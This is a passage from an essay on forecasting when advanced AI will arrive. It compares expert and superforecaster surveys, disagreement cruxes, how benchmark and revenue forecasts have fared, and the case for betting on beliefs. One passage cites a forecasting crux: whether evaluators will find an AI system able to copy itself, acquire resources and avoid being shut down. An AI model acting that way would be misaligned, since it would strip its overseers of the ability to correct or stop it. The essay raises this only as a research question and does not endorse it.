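The 2073 date is hard to interpret because it pools contradictory answers to two questions. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He argues for pooling partly because readers tend to see only the date for tasks. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 survey, six gave only that date, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. So the survey is known for the 2047 date, though half of its evidence points to the next century.

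The spread of opinion is probably more useful than the median. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, many respondents gave probabilities close to zero and many others gave probabilities close to 100%, with fewer in between. Rather few people therefore hold a view near the median. The median can also move a long way if a modest number of respondents shift from one group to the other, so a change of a decade or two may not mean much.

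Adamczewski concedes that some of this spread may not be disagreement. If the same people would give different dates when the question changes slightly, one could call their opinion unstable or undefined. He still thinks a pooled number is worth having, since readers will remember one number anyway.

### Who answers as an expert

Everyone in the XPT answered the same questions, so differences in the questions can't explain the 14-year gap in 2022. One possible explanation is that a four-month tournament about threats to humanity attracts a particular kind of expert. Ties to effective altruism were far more common among the XPT's experts than among its superforecasters. The larger follow-up group gave lower odds of explosive growth, which fits this explanation. But correcting LEAP's panel for such ties hardly changed its forecasts, so this kind of selection probably matters a lot in a group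 of five but little in a group of 339.

AI Impacts tries to avoid volunteers altogether. Katja Grace, who leads its surveys, writes in *FAQ*, a post on the organisation's blog, that for the 2023 survey the team emailed every author it could reach from six leading publication venues, around 20,000 people. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the team offered to pay respondents. About 15% took part. In 2024 the response rate fell to 10%, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

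A response rate of 10% or 15% is normal for a survey of this size, and Grace cites a comparable survey of AI researchers that had a 4% response rate. But when 85% of people don't reply, statistics alone can't limit how far the sample's median is from the profession's. Trusting the sample's median depends on evidence that people's opinions had little to do with whether they replied.

Some of that evidence is good. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, which means few quit because they objected to the questions. By contrast, about half of the XPT's experts reportedly dropped out. Grace also separately analysed respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very capable machines. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, the same as everybody else's. This is strong evidence against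 the claim that worried people were overrepresented in the survey, but it concerns risk, and the same check on arrival dates would be more useful here.

Where the known biases in AI Impacts' sample affect dates, they seem to make them later. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others did. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented in 2024 too, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds its invitees. The bias in the XPT's expert sample probably made its dates earlier, so the two expert medians may be biased in opposite directions.

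Sceptics often point to commercial interest as well. The heads of AI companies, who give dates between 2026 and 2029, raise enormous sums from investors who would pay less for a slower technology. Specialists who work in the industry can face the same suspicion. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, a post in the newsletter Klement on Investing, discusses a 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and others of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The AI specialists expected a larger boost to growth than the other groups did, which the post attributes partly to people promoting their own business.

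That may be true of some of them, but the evidence for it is thin. People who think AI will soon be powerful are more likely to go and work on it, so the belief can come before the financial interest. On the LEAP panel, industry staff gave much the same forecasts as economists. The company leaders' forecasts have also been more accurate than one would expect from a sales pitch. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the leaders were only a little too optimistic. Most of what they had expected within six months took between six and 18 months. A small error over 18 months doesn't guarantee a small error about AGI. In any case, the chief executives' statements aren't included in the expert medians in the XPT or LEAP, so their motives can't explain why those medians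 differ from the superforecasters'.

### Base rates and trend lines

Forecasters with a good record on world events usually start with a *base rate*, the frequency with which similar things have happened before, and adjust it for the details of the case. This approach, called taking the outside view, tends to give late dates for transformative AI, because the world economy has never grown nearly as fast as it would with such AI, and most technologies take decades to spread.

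In a 2025 podcast from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, Ege Erdil said that before he knew much about AI, he would have put the median date for economic growth of 30% a year some 200 years away. His colleague Matthew Barnett had started with a date late in this century. Both had since seen the same evidence and moved in the same direction, but in 2025 Barnett's dates were still much earlier. Barnett suggested that they might have been updating in the same way from different starting points. Two people who do that can keep disagreeing for a long time if the evidence isn't strong enough to outweigh their starting points.

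Extrapolating from AI's own progress usually gives earlier dates, but the date depends on which trend the forecaster picks. In 2025 Patel, a podcaster, asked Erdil and his business partner Tamay Besiroglu why full automation of remote work should take another 30 years. Erdil replied that AI had automated only a tiny share of the economy, and that extending that trend would put full automation centuries away. He didn't believe that forecast, but used it to argue that no existing trend runs all the way to full automation. Patel later cited a different trend, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, which was doubling about every seven months and would reach month-long tasks by about 2030.

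Besiroglu's way of counting falls between the two. He estimated that over the previous ten years AI had gained roughly one major ability every three years, first playing complex games, then using language, then abstract reasoning and coding. During that time the computing power used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or about three for each ability. He named some abilities that might still be missing, such as staying coherent over very long tasks, acting autonomously, and understanding images and sound as fully as a person does.

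If three abilities are missing, the past pace suggests about nine more years. But if each needs three orders of magnitude more computing power, the three together would need nine, and Besiroglu thought that only three or four were left before the cost became a sizeable fraction of world output. Growth in computing power would then be enough for only one of the three abilities, and better algorithms would have to supply the other two. Most of the inputs are guesses, including the number of missing abilities, and someone who thinks that only one is missing could use the same method to argue for AGI before 2030.

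### What happened when the two sides talked

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether closer contact would bring the two ways of thinking together. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The study was about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, so it bears on arrival dates only indirectly. But its 22 participants were the same kinds of people as in the XPT, with domain experts on the concerned side and mainly superforecasters on the sceptical side.

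Over eight weeks the participants made forecasts, studied and discussed each other's arguments, and then searched for *cruxes*, which were questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's forecast for 2100. At the end, the concerned group's median forecast was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR, or a similar body, would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A good crux has to be uncertain, and its answer has to bring the two groups closer together. If both sides expect a "yes", or if a "yes" would make both more worried by the same amount, learning the answer doesn't narrow the gap. The institute estimated that answering this question would close about one percentage point of the roughly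 20-point gap. The participants found no event in the next few years that would settle most of their disagreement.

The sceptics and the concerned group were much closer on a longer horizon. For the next thousand years, and for a wider set of harms that included a major fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Part of the dispute was therefore about speed, as it had been in the XPT.

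A 2025 pilot study by METR and the institute, with eight experts and ten superforecasters, found a crux that explained far more of the disagreement. The crux was whether AI will speed up its own development. The study measured this by growth in *effective compute*, which combines spending on computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration.

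| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme effects on society | over 18% | under 0.5% |

The condition about month-long projects reduced the gap from 12 points to 2.5, and nearly all of the change came from the superforecasters. People change their forecast most when they are told to assume something they had doubted. For example, a superforecaster who gives the acceleration an 18% chance if AI can handle such projects, a 3% chance if it can't, and an 8% chance overall must think there is a one-in-three chance that AI will get there, because 0.18 × 1/3 + 0.03 × 2/3 = 0.08. The 3% is invented, but the general point holds for similar figures. An expert whose forecast barely changes either expects AI to manage those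 projects anyway or thinks that managing them makes little difference. Much of the initial disagreement was therefore probably about how soon AI would be able to do long, open-ended research.

Both groups said that scores above human level on RE-Bench, a test of research tasks that take about a day, would hardly change their forecasts, since many participants already expected AI to master it by 2027. One participant said the benchmark captures too little of the novelty and open-ended planning that research needs.

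The bottom row of the table covers events such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, and a raised likelihood of disasters on the scale of COVID. No condition closed the gap on these events, not even a tenfold acceleration. METR concluded from the written explanations that the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided on whether that acceleration meant AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme effects.

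These are the opinions of 18 people, some of whom differed by several orders of magnitude on the same question. The experts were also unusual, because all had experience forecasting AI trends and only one had a doctorate in computer science. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless cites the pilot in its discussion of how far automation might speed up AI research. It adds that the forecasters' estimates rose to 18% under the month-long condition, but this is true only of the superforecasters, because the experts were already above 18% without the condition.

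### An intelligence explosion before 2029

People who work on AI full time also disagree about this feedback loop. In November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. According to Patel's summary, Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, one that produces AI more competent than any human expert, at around 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil was a little more sceptical in the conversation, giving 10–20% over the next three years, a window that runs into late 2029.

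The explosion they have in mind is a *software-only singularity*. The stock of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed while AI systems learn to use it more efficiently. The improved systems find further efficiencies, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude of efficiency gains before it runs out. Erdil described the result as something like ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the existing evidence is too weak to make this likely.

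Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. Once that happens, he expects progress to speed up, probably by a lot, and current weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs to learn, to disappear fairly quickly.

Kokotajlo and Erdil could agree on the first step, the chance that AI research is fully automated in time, and still be far apart overall. Suppose both put that chance at 80%. For an overall chance above 50%, Kokotajlo would need to think that the loop takes off in more than 62.5% of those cases. For an overall chance of 15%, Erdil would need a figure of about 19%. The 80% is only an illustration, but it shows how much the overall estimate can depend on the second step. Very little direct evidence about that step exists, since nobody has yet watched a fully automated research programme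 run.

Erdil's doubts come from his view of which abilities matter to the economy. In the Epoch AI podcast, he said he had learned little from progress in mathematics and competitive programming, because very few people do these for a living. He looked instead for competence at ordinary work, such as carrying out a plan and changing it as circumstances change. He expected this to be harder for AI, for a reason related to Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy are often hard for machines.

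Erdil argues that evolution has had a long time to perfect the skills nearly everybody shares, such as handling objects, so those skills vary little from one person to the next. Evolution has not perfected the skills that vary a lot, so machines can overtake people at them more easily. In chess, for example, moving a program from the level of an ordinary club player to that of a world champion took about five orders of magnitude of hardware and software progress, which is a very large gap within one species. Erdil admits that the rule has exceptions.

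Erdil applies similar reasoning to jobs. When Patel suggested that everything people do at a computer is made up of small jobs like booking a flight, Erdil agreed that each piece is simple but asked who puts the pieces together. His point is close to the distinction between tasks and occupations, which changed the answers of AI Impacts' respondents by decades, and it suggests that some of them may have had a real difference in mind. On Kokotajlo's view the distinction matters less, because automated researchers would also solve the problem of putting the pieces together.

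Erdil's own dates have moved a long way, as his statements over three years show.

| When he said it | What he was dating | Median |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI that can do any job that people could do remotely | about 40 years away, or 2063 |
| 2025, Epoch AI podcast | the same | about 30 years away, or 2055 |
| 2025, Patel's podcast | AI that can do literally all remote work | around 2045 |
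| November 2026 | "full automation" | 2040 |

The two dates from 2025 are ten years apart although the targets are almost identical, which suggests that a person's median year can be a rough estimate. Patel's summary doesn't define "full automation". If it includes physical work, Erdil has brought his date forward by more than the table shows. In 2025 he also made a separate forecast that economic growth above 5% a year was about 35 years away.

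Barnett had challenged Erdil on this pattern. If a forecaster's revisions all go the same way, the next one is predictable, and a consistent forecaster should make it now. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised his view often enough to suspect a bias. He has since moved his forecast earlier again, which strengthens Barnett's case, although part of that move could come from a change in what he was forecasting.

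Some of the evidence that Erdil once asked for has begun to appear. In 2025 he thought AI was still very far from being able to play an unfamiliar game from the online shop Steam, noting that Claude, Anthropic's model, had been stuck for 48 hours in one cave in Pokémon Red. Besiroglu said that an AI able to finish such a game would change his mind substantially. By November 2026 Erdil expected AI to beat any game on Steam within the next year, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Yet his median was only five years earlier than the one he had given Patel in 2025. He had told Epoch AI that the fast-growing revenue of AI companies was the most informative evidence he had seen, so giving less weight to games would be consistent with his views.

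Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo both consider the difference between their probabilities fairly small. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so Erdil would move to 50% if he saw evidence four times as likely under Kokotajlo's view as under his own. Someone starting at 10% would need evidence nine times as likely, and the superforecasters who gave AGI by 2030 a 1% chance in 2022 would have needed evidence 99 times as likely.

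The coming year will provide some evidence, though perhaps less than Patel implies in introducing Kokotajlo as someone who expects superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo himself said that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not that year. If he gives it 55% and Erdil gives it, say, 10%, a year without it is twice as likely on Erdil's view as on Kokotajlo's (90% against 45%). An observer who began 2027 thinking the two views equally credible would end such a year giving Erdil's a two-thirds probability.

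## Which forecasts have held up so far

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the XPT had known answers. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on them overall. Both groups had expected much slower AI progress than happened, and the superforecasters' errors were larger. Most forecasts of AI's abilities since then have also underestimated progress, but forecasters who expected little effect on GDP and employment by now have been right.

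### The first answers from the XPT

Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks, standard tests developers use to compare their models. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. A fourth question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and AI did so in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to the actual results.

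| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The Olympiad result is the most striking but the least informative about AI's ability. Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If the fifth problem had been slightly harder, both companies would have missed gold, and the forecasts would have looked a little more accurate.

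Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but their less accurate forecasts on climate technology offset this. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

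In both fields, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. A sceptic can reasonably suspect that specialists tend to expect a lot of progress in their own field, and that AI happened to be the field where this made their forecasts more accurate. But that doesn't explain why the AI specialists also underestimated progress.

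Individual forecasters from both groups in the tournament easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they did not beat two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

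Superforecasters outside the XPT also underestimated the speed of AI progress. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on MATH and other benchmarks. According to Sarma and colleagues, superforecasters working through the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts and Steinhardt's were the best calibrated, meaning that their probabilities most closely matched how often the predicted outcomes happened.

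### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

LEAP's panellists made their forecasts after ChatGPT and several years of rising scores, yet most still underestimated the pace of progress. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the panel experts' median forecasts as 55% accuracy by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reports that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and remembers this as higher than most forecasts. That is hard to reconcile with a panel median of 55% a year later, unless many panellists expected a large jump in 2027.

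On the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33%.

This miss is smaller than it looks. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. A score of five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 62%. Todd gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight problems. Either score beats the forecast for 2026, but on a test this small, a few problems more or less could change the forecast's error from modest to enormous.

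METR measures the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time. Experts and superforecasters expected this to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, and a model had come close to that by early May. Their forecasts will be right only if progress almost stops for the rest of the year. If the length instead doubles every seven months, it will be between six and seven hours by the end of December, close to Todd's forecast of six.

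Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue and the use of AI at work. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they passed $100 billion in July. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work at the end of 2025, about the same share as in late 2024, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

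People who already expected fast progress made better forecasts. At the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, asked readers to forecast several measures for the end of that year. Of the 421 people who answered, half expected that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the results.

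| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
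| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, but predicted somewhat too much progress on SWE-bench Verified and too little on the other two. They greatly overestimated public concern. They underestimated revenue by almost half, and only part of that error came from the survey's starting figure, which was some months old. Epoch AI calculates that the correct starting figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from that starting figure, but revenue actually grew 4.8 times.

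*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo's group, was meant to describe an especially fast path, and Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace. Revenue, however, has grown faster than in the scenario. The scenario gives the largest AI company annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

An older set of forecasts did well over a longer period. In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the answers with what had happened by 2023 and judged them "just right" overall. AI could write a school essay by then, but it still couldn't fold laundry or win at the video game Angry Birds. So specialists don't always underestimate AI. The consistent underestimates come mostly from the years since 2021.

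### The forecasts about mathematics

The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematical research. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that the median in this survey, described in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was about 2054. That is 12 years after the survey's combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task. This order is odd, even though the two figures come from different ways of combining answers and famous problems are harder than most of a mathematician's work.

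On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). Todd notes that formally validating the result could take several years, but that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

LEAP's panellists expected such a result sooner than the AI Impacts respondents did, but not this soon. Murphy and colleagues report that experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), they gave 10% for the earliest date on the question. Todd gave 7% by December 2027. Even in the summer of 2026, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving one that year at 5%.

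Todd calls the 7% "woefully off", which is fair as a judgement about AI, but the forecast may still score well. The panel's question counts a solution only after the Clay Mathematics Institute has accepted it, which is why Dan Mayland gave just 2% for 2027. With the institute's two-year wait, a solution announced in September 2026 can't qualify before the autumn of 2028, so the panel's low figures for 2027 will probably score as accurate.

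Todd attributes the miss to underestimating how quickly FrontierMath scores would rise and overestimating the gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Some gap does exist. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) concludes from AI's scores on the hardest FrontierMath tier that AI can solve a typical well-defined research problem about 90% of the time. FrontierMath also lists 49 problems that nobody had solved. By autumn 2026, AI had solved five of them alone, and people working with AI had solved five more.

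The ten solved problems included six of the 22 that FrontierMath classes as moderately interesting, two of the 18 solid results, one of the six major advances and one of the three breakthroughs. These numbers are too small to show a trend, but they don't support the idea that AI can solve only unimportant problems.

### From test scores to arrival dates

Astral Codex Ten describes two readings of this record. The first is that forecasters made a single mistake about how fast AI would improve, which made dozens of forecasts wrong because AI's abilities tend to rise together. Even good forecasters are sometimes surprised by a 5% event, so their next forecasts should be no worse than usual. The second is that their method of starting from base rates and adjusting a little fails in this field. That method usually beats reasoning from a big idea, but here the idea that more computing power reliably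 produces more capable models has done better.

Portfolio gives 2061 as the combined forecast for machines doing every task in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. The date had barely moved by 2022, then came forward by about 17 years over the next two surveys, which looks more like the effect of one shock than a steady bias. LEAP's results count against the one-shock explanation, because its panellists had already seen the shock and could have corrected for it, but still expected too little progress.

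If the second reading is right, forecasters should expect benchmark scores to keep rising fast, but how much they can infer about AGI from that depends on how well the scores represent real work. RE-Bench is meant to measure AI's ability to do AI research, but Epoch AI notes that its tasks are clean, give quick feedback and mostly run one at a time, unlike real research on millions of lines of code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar point about software tasks, which leave out limited resources, incomplete information and coordination with others. It adds that experts disagree about whether the gains in mathematics and programming will carry over to other fields.

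In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people with later dates. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the small edge for the group with later dates was not statistically significant. One explanation is that forecasters can agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they mean, which no benchmark result can settle. Erdil, for example, expects fast progress on benchmarks but thinks they are weak evidence about ordinary jobs.

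Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This fits the view that AI gets better at tests much faster than it changes work, but it also fits short timelines, since few people with short timelines expected large effects by 2026 either. Revenue is harder for sceptics to explain. Customers are paying AI companies far more than even optimistic forecasters expected, and companies don't usually increase spending several times over on a product that only does well in tests.

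It is also unclear whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to dates decades away. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead, but that comparison covers less than a year. Researchers rarely test longer forecasts because they would have to wait decades for the results, and Astral Codex Ten cites only one encouraging exception, a study of forecasts over 25 years.

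The XPT organisers hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust, but so far they can't. The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and found that the most and least accurate groups had similar views about existential risk. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero. The analysis covers risk rather than arrival dates, and its accuracy scores include questions on hydrogen prices as well as AI. A person can be good at forecasting one and poor at the other, so a ranking based only on AI questions might be more useful. But so few AI questions have resolved that this ranking would mostly reflect how optimistic each person was about AI in 2022.

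### How far a sceptic should move

The ratios in the last column of the XPT table allow a rough comparison of the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts. If the four AI results were independent, multiplying the ratios (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7) would make the results about 65 times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. If they were one result observed four times, the ratio would be about 3.

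The tournament's figures for AGI by 2050 were 20.5% for superforecasters and 46% for experts. A sceptic who in 2022 gave 90% weight to the superforecasters' view and 10% to the experts' would have put the probability at about 23%.

| How the four results count | Confidence in the experts' view | Chance of AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any results | 10% | 23% |
| As one result | 25% | 27% |
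| As four independent results | 88% | 43% |

The right answer lies between the bottom two rows, and a figure in the thirties seems reasonable. The four results clearly overlap, since anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have got all four wrong. The errors on LEAP are partly new evidence, though, because the panellists made those forecasts three years later and with more information. The superforecasters now give about 44%, although the change in the question's form may explain some of that.

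This calculation can't produce short timelines, because it only moves confidence between two views, and the more optimistic one gave AGI by 2030 a 9% chance. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, so a sceptic should also give some weight to views that expect faster progress than either did. The AI Digest survey illustrates why benchmark results alone can't determine how much weight.

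How far sceptics should revise their forecasts depends on why they expected late dates. Those who thought AI would struggle with hard reasoning have lost their main argument and should move their forecasts much earlier. Those who accepted that AI would master tests but doubted that it would do whole jobs have lost much less, and should give more weight to revenue and use at work.

Carlini (2025), a machine-learning researcher, asked people for 90% confidence intervals on questions about AI. When asked how the best system would rank in a programming contest, people gave ranges so narrow and conflicting that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be. Well-calibrated 90% intervals would contain the answer nine times in ten, so sceptics on either side should widen their ranges.

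Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development should move sceptics most, since METR's 2025 pilot had identified this as a major crux. At the time, superforecasters gave an 8% chance that progress would triple in speed for two years before 2029. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone is therefore speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of them, gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

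A doubling at one company falls short of a tripling that lasts two years, and METR's range is wide. But the people who gave the 8% figure had not seen any such acceleration, and a sceptic who still holds that figure needs a reason to think the speed-up will stop at a doubling.

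## The argument that a sceptic ought to bet

Anyone who still gives AGI by 2030 a 2% chance, after so many forecasts of AI progress have proved too low, will eventually hear "then bet on it". People who say this assume that the odds a person will accept show what that person believes. The idea began as a theory of what probability is, and a few economists later turned it into a rule for how people should behave in arguments.

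### Probability as a price

In the 1920s and 1930s the British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently argued that a probability is a person's degree of belief, not a property of the world. De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, gave the example of a company's budget. Every figure in it rests on what somebody finds plausible, and without that judgement the budget would be only arithmetic.

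Both men used bets to measure degrees of belief. In de Finetti's version, a person names a price for a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens. Somebody else then chooses whether to buy the ticket from them or sell it to them at that price. Naming a price they think too high or too low risks a losing trade, so the person does best to name the one they think fair. That price is their probability, as in a prediction market.

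An opponent can also exploit inconsistent prices. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2040, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The opponent can sell them both tickets for $1.20 and will pay out only $1, so the buyer loses 20 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. It gives people a reason to keep their probabilities consistent, but someone who prices AGI by 2040 at 2 cents and someone who prices it at 90 cents can both be consistent.

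De Finetti's rules oblige the person stating a probability to bet on whichever side the opponent picks, while a sceptic in an ordinary argument can decline. He also wanted small stakes, because an extra dollar is worth less to a person the more they have, so large sums would distort the probability they state. His theory therefore supports a challenge to bet $10 much better than a challenge to bet $10,000.

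Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, defends de Finetti's theory against several critics, including the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, who doubt that being ready to bet is the same as having a belief. Someone who doesn't care about money can still think it will probably rain. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* discusses evidence that people's beliefs are often vague and that gambles model them poorly. A sceptic might think the chance of AGI by 2030 is somewhere between 2% and 20%, and so refuse to bet either way at 10%. That is a fair reason to turn down some bets, but not an even-money bet against AGI by 2030, since 50% is far outside the range.

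### A rule for people who make claims

The economist Robin Hanson thought universities reward academics more for telling a good story than for being right. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) proposed public betting markets on scientific questions, and a custom that anyone who makes a firm claim should back it with at least a token bet. His main example was Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift other scientists dismissed as impossible in 1915 and accepted in the 1960s. Hanson imagined Wegener offering a token bet at 1-to-4 odds, and so claiming at least a 20% chance of being right. His opponents would have had to accept that estimate or stake enough money to move the odds, instead of defeating him by ignoring or ridiculing him.

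Later evidence supports the market part of the proposal. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) reports that a prediction market did a very good job of predicting which of 21 social-science studies from *Nature* and *Science* would replicate. But a market pools the views of many traders, which is quite different from one person challenging another to bet on a date years away.

During the 2012 US presidential election, Nate Silver publicly challenged a sceptic of his forecast to bet. His model gave Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of winning, and later 80.9%. The television presenter Joe Scarborough thought the race was 50-50 and called Silver a joke. According to The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*, Silver offered to bet $1,000, and then $2,000, with the money going to the Red Cross. Adweek's *New York Times Public Editor Gets it Wrong* quotes the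 challenge: "If you think it's a toss-up, let's bet."

The *New York Times*, which published Silver's blog, disapproved. Alex Tabarrok, a colleague of Hanson's, replied in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012) that a bet costs a careless talker more than an honest one, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief. He added that, as in de Finetti's rule, Silver should take either side at the odds his model implied, between 3 and 4 to 1, and could toss a coin to choose. Tabarrok also wanted the newspaper to bet part of Silver's salary on his forecasts, without telling him which side it had taken until the election was over.

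Silver's offer was a poor test of Scarborough's sincerity. At his estimate of 80.9%, Silver expected to gain about $1,236 from an even-money bet of $2,000. But someone who really thinks a race is 50-50 expects to gain nothing from an even-money bet, and can decline it without contradicting themselves. To put pressure on Scarborough, Silver needed to stake something like $3,000 against Scarborough's $2,000. Someone who thought the race was 50-50 would then expect to gain $500, and Silver would still expect to gain about $1,045.

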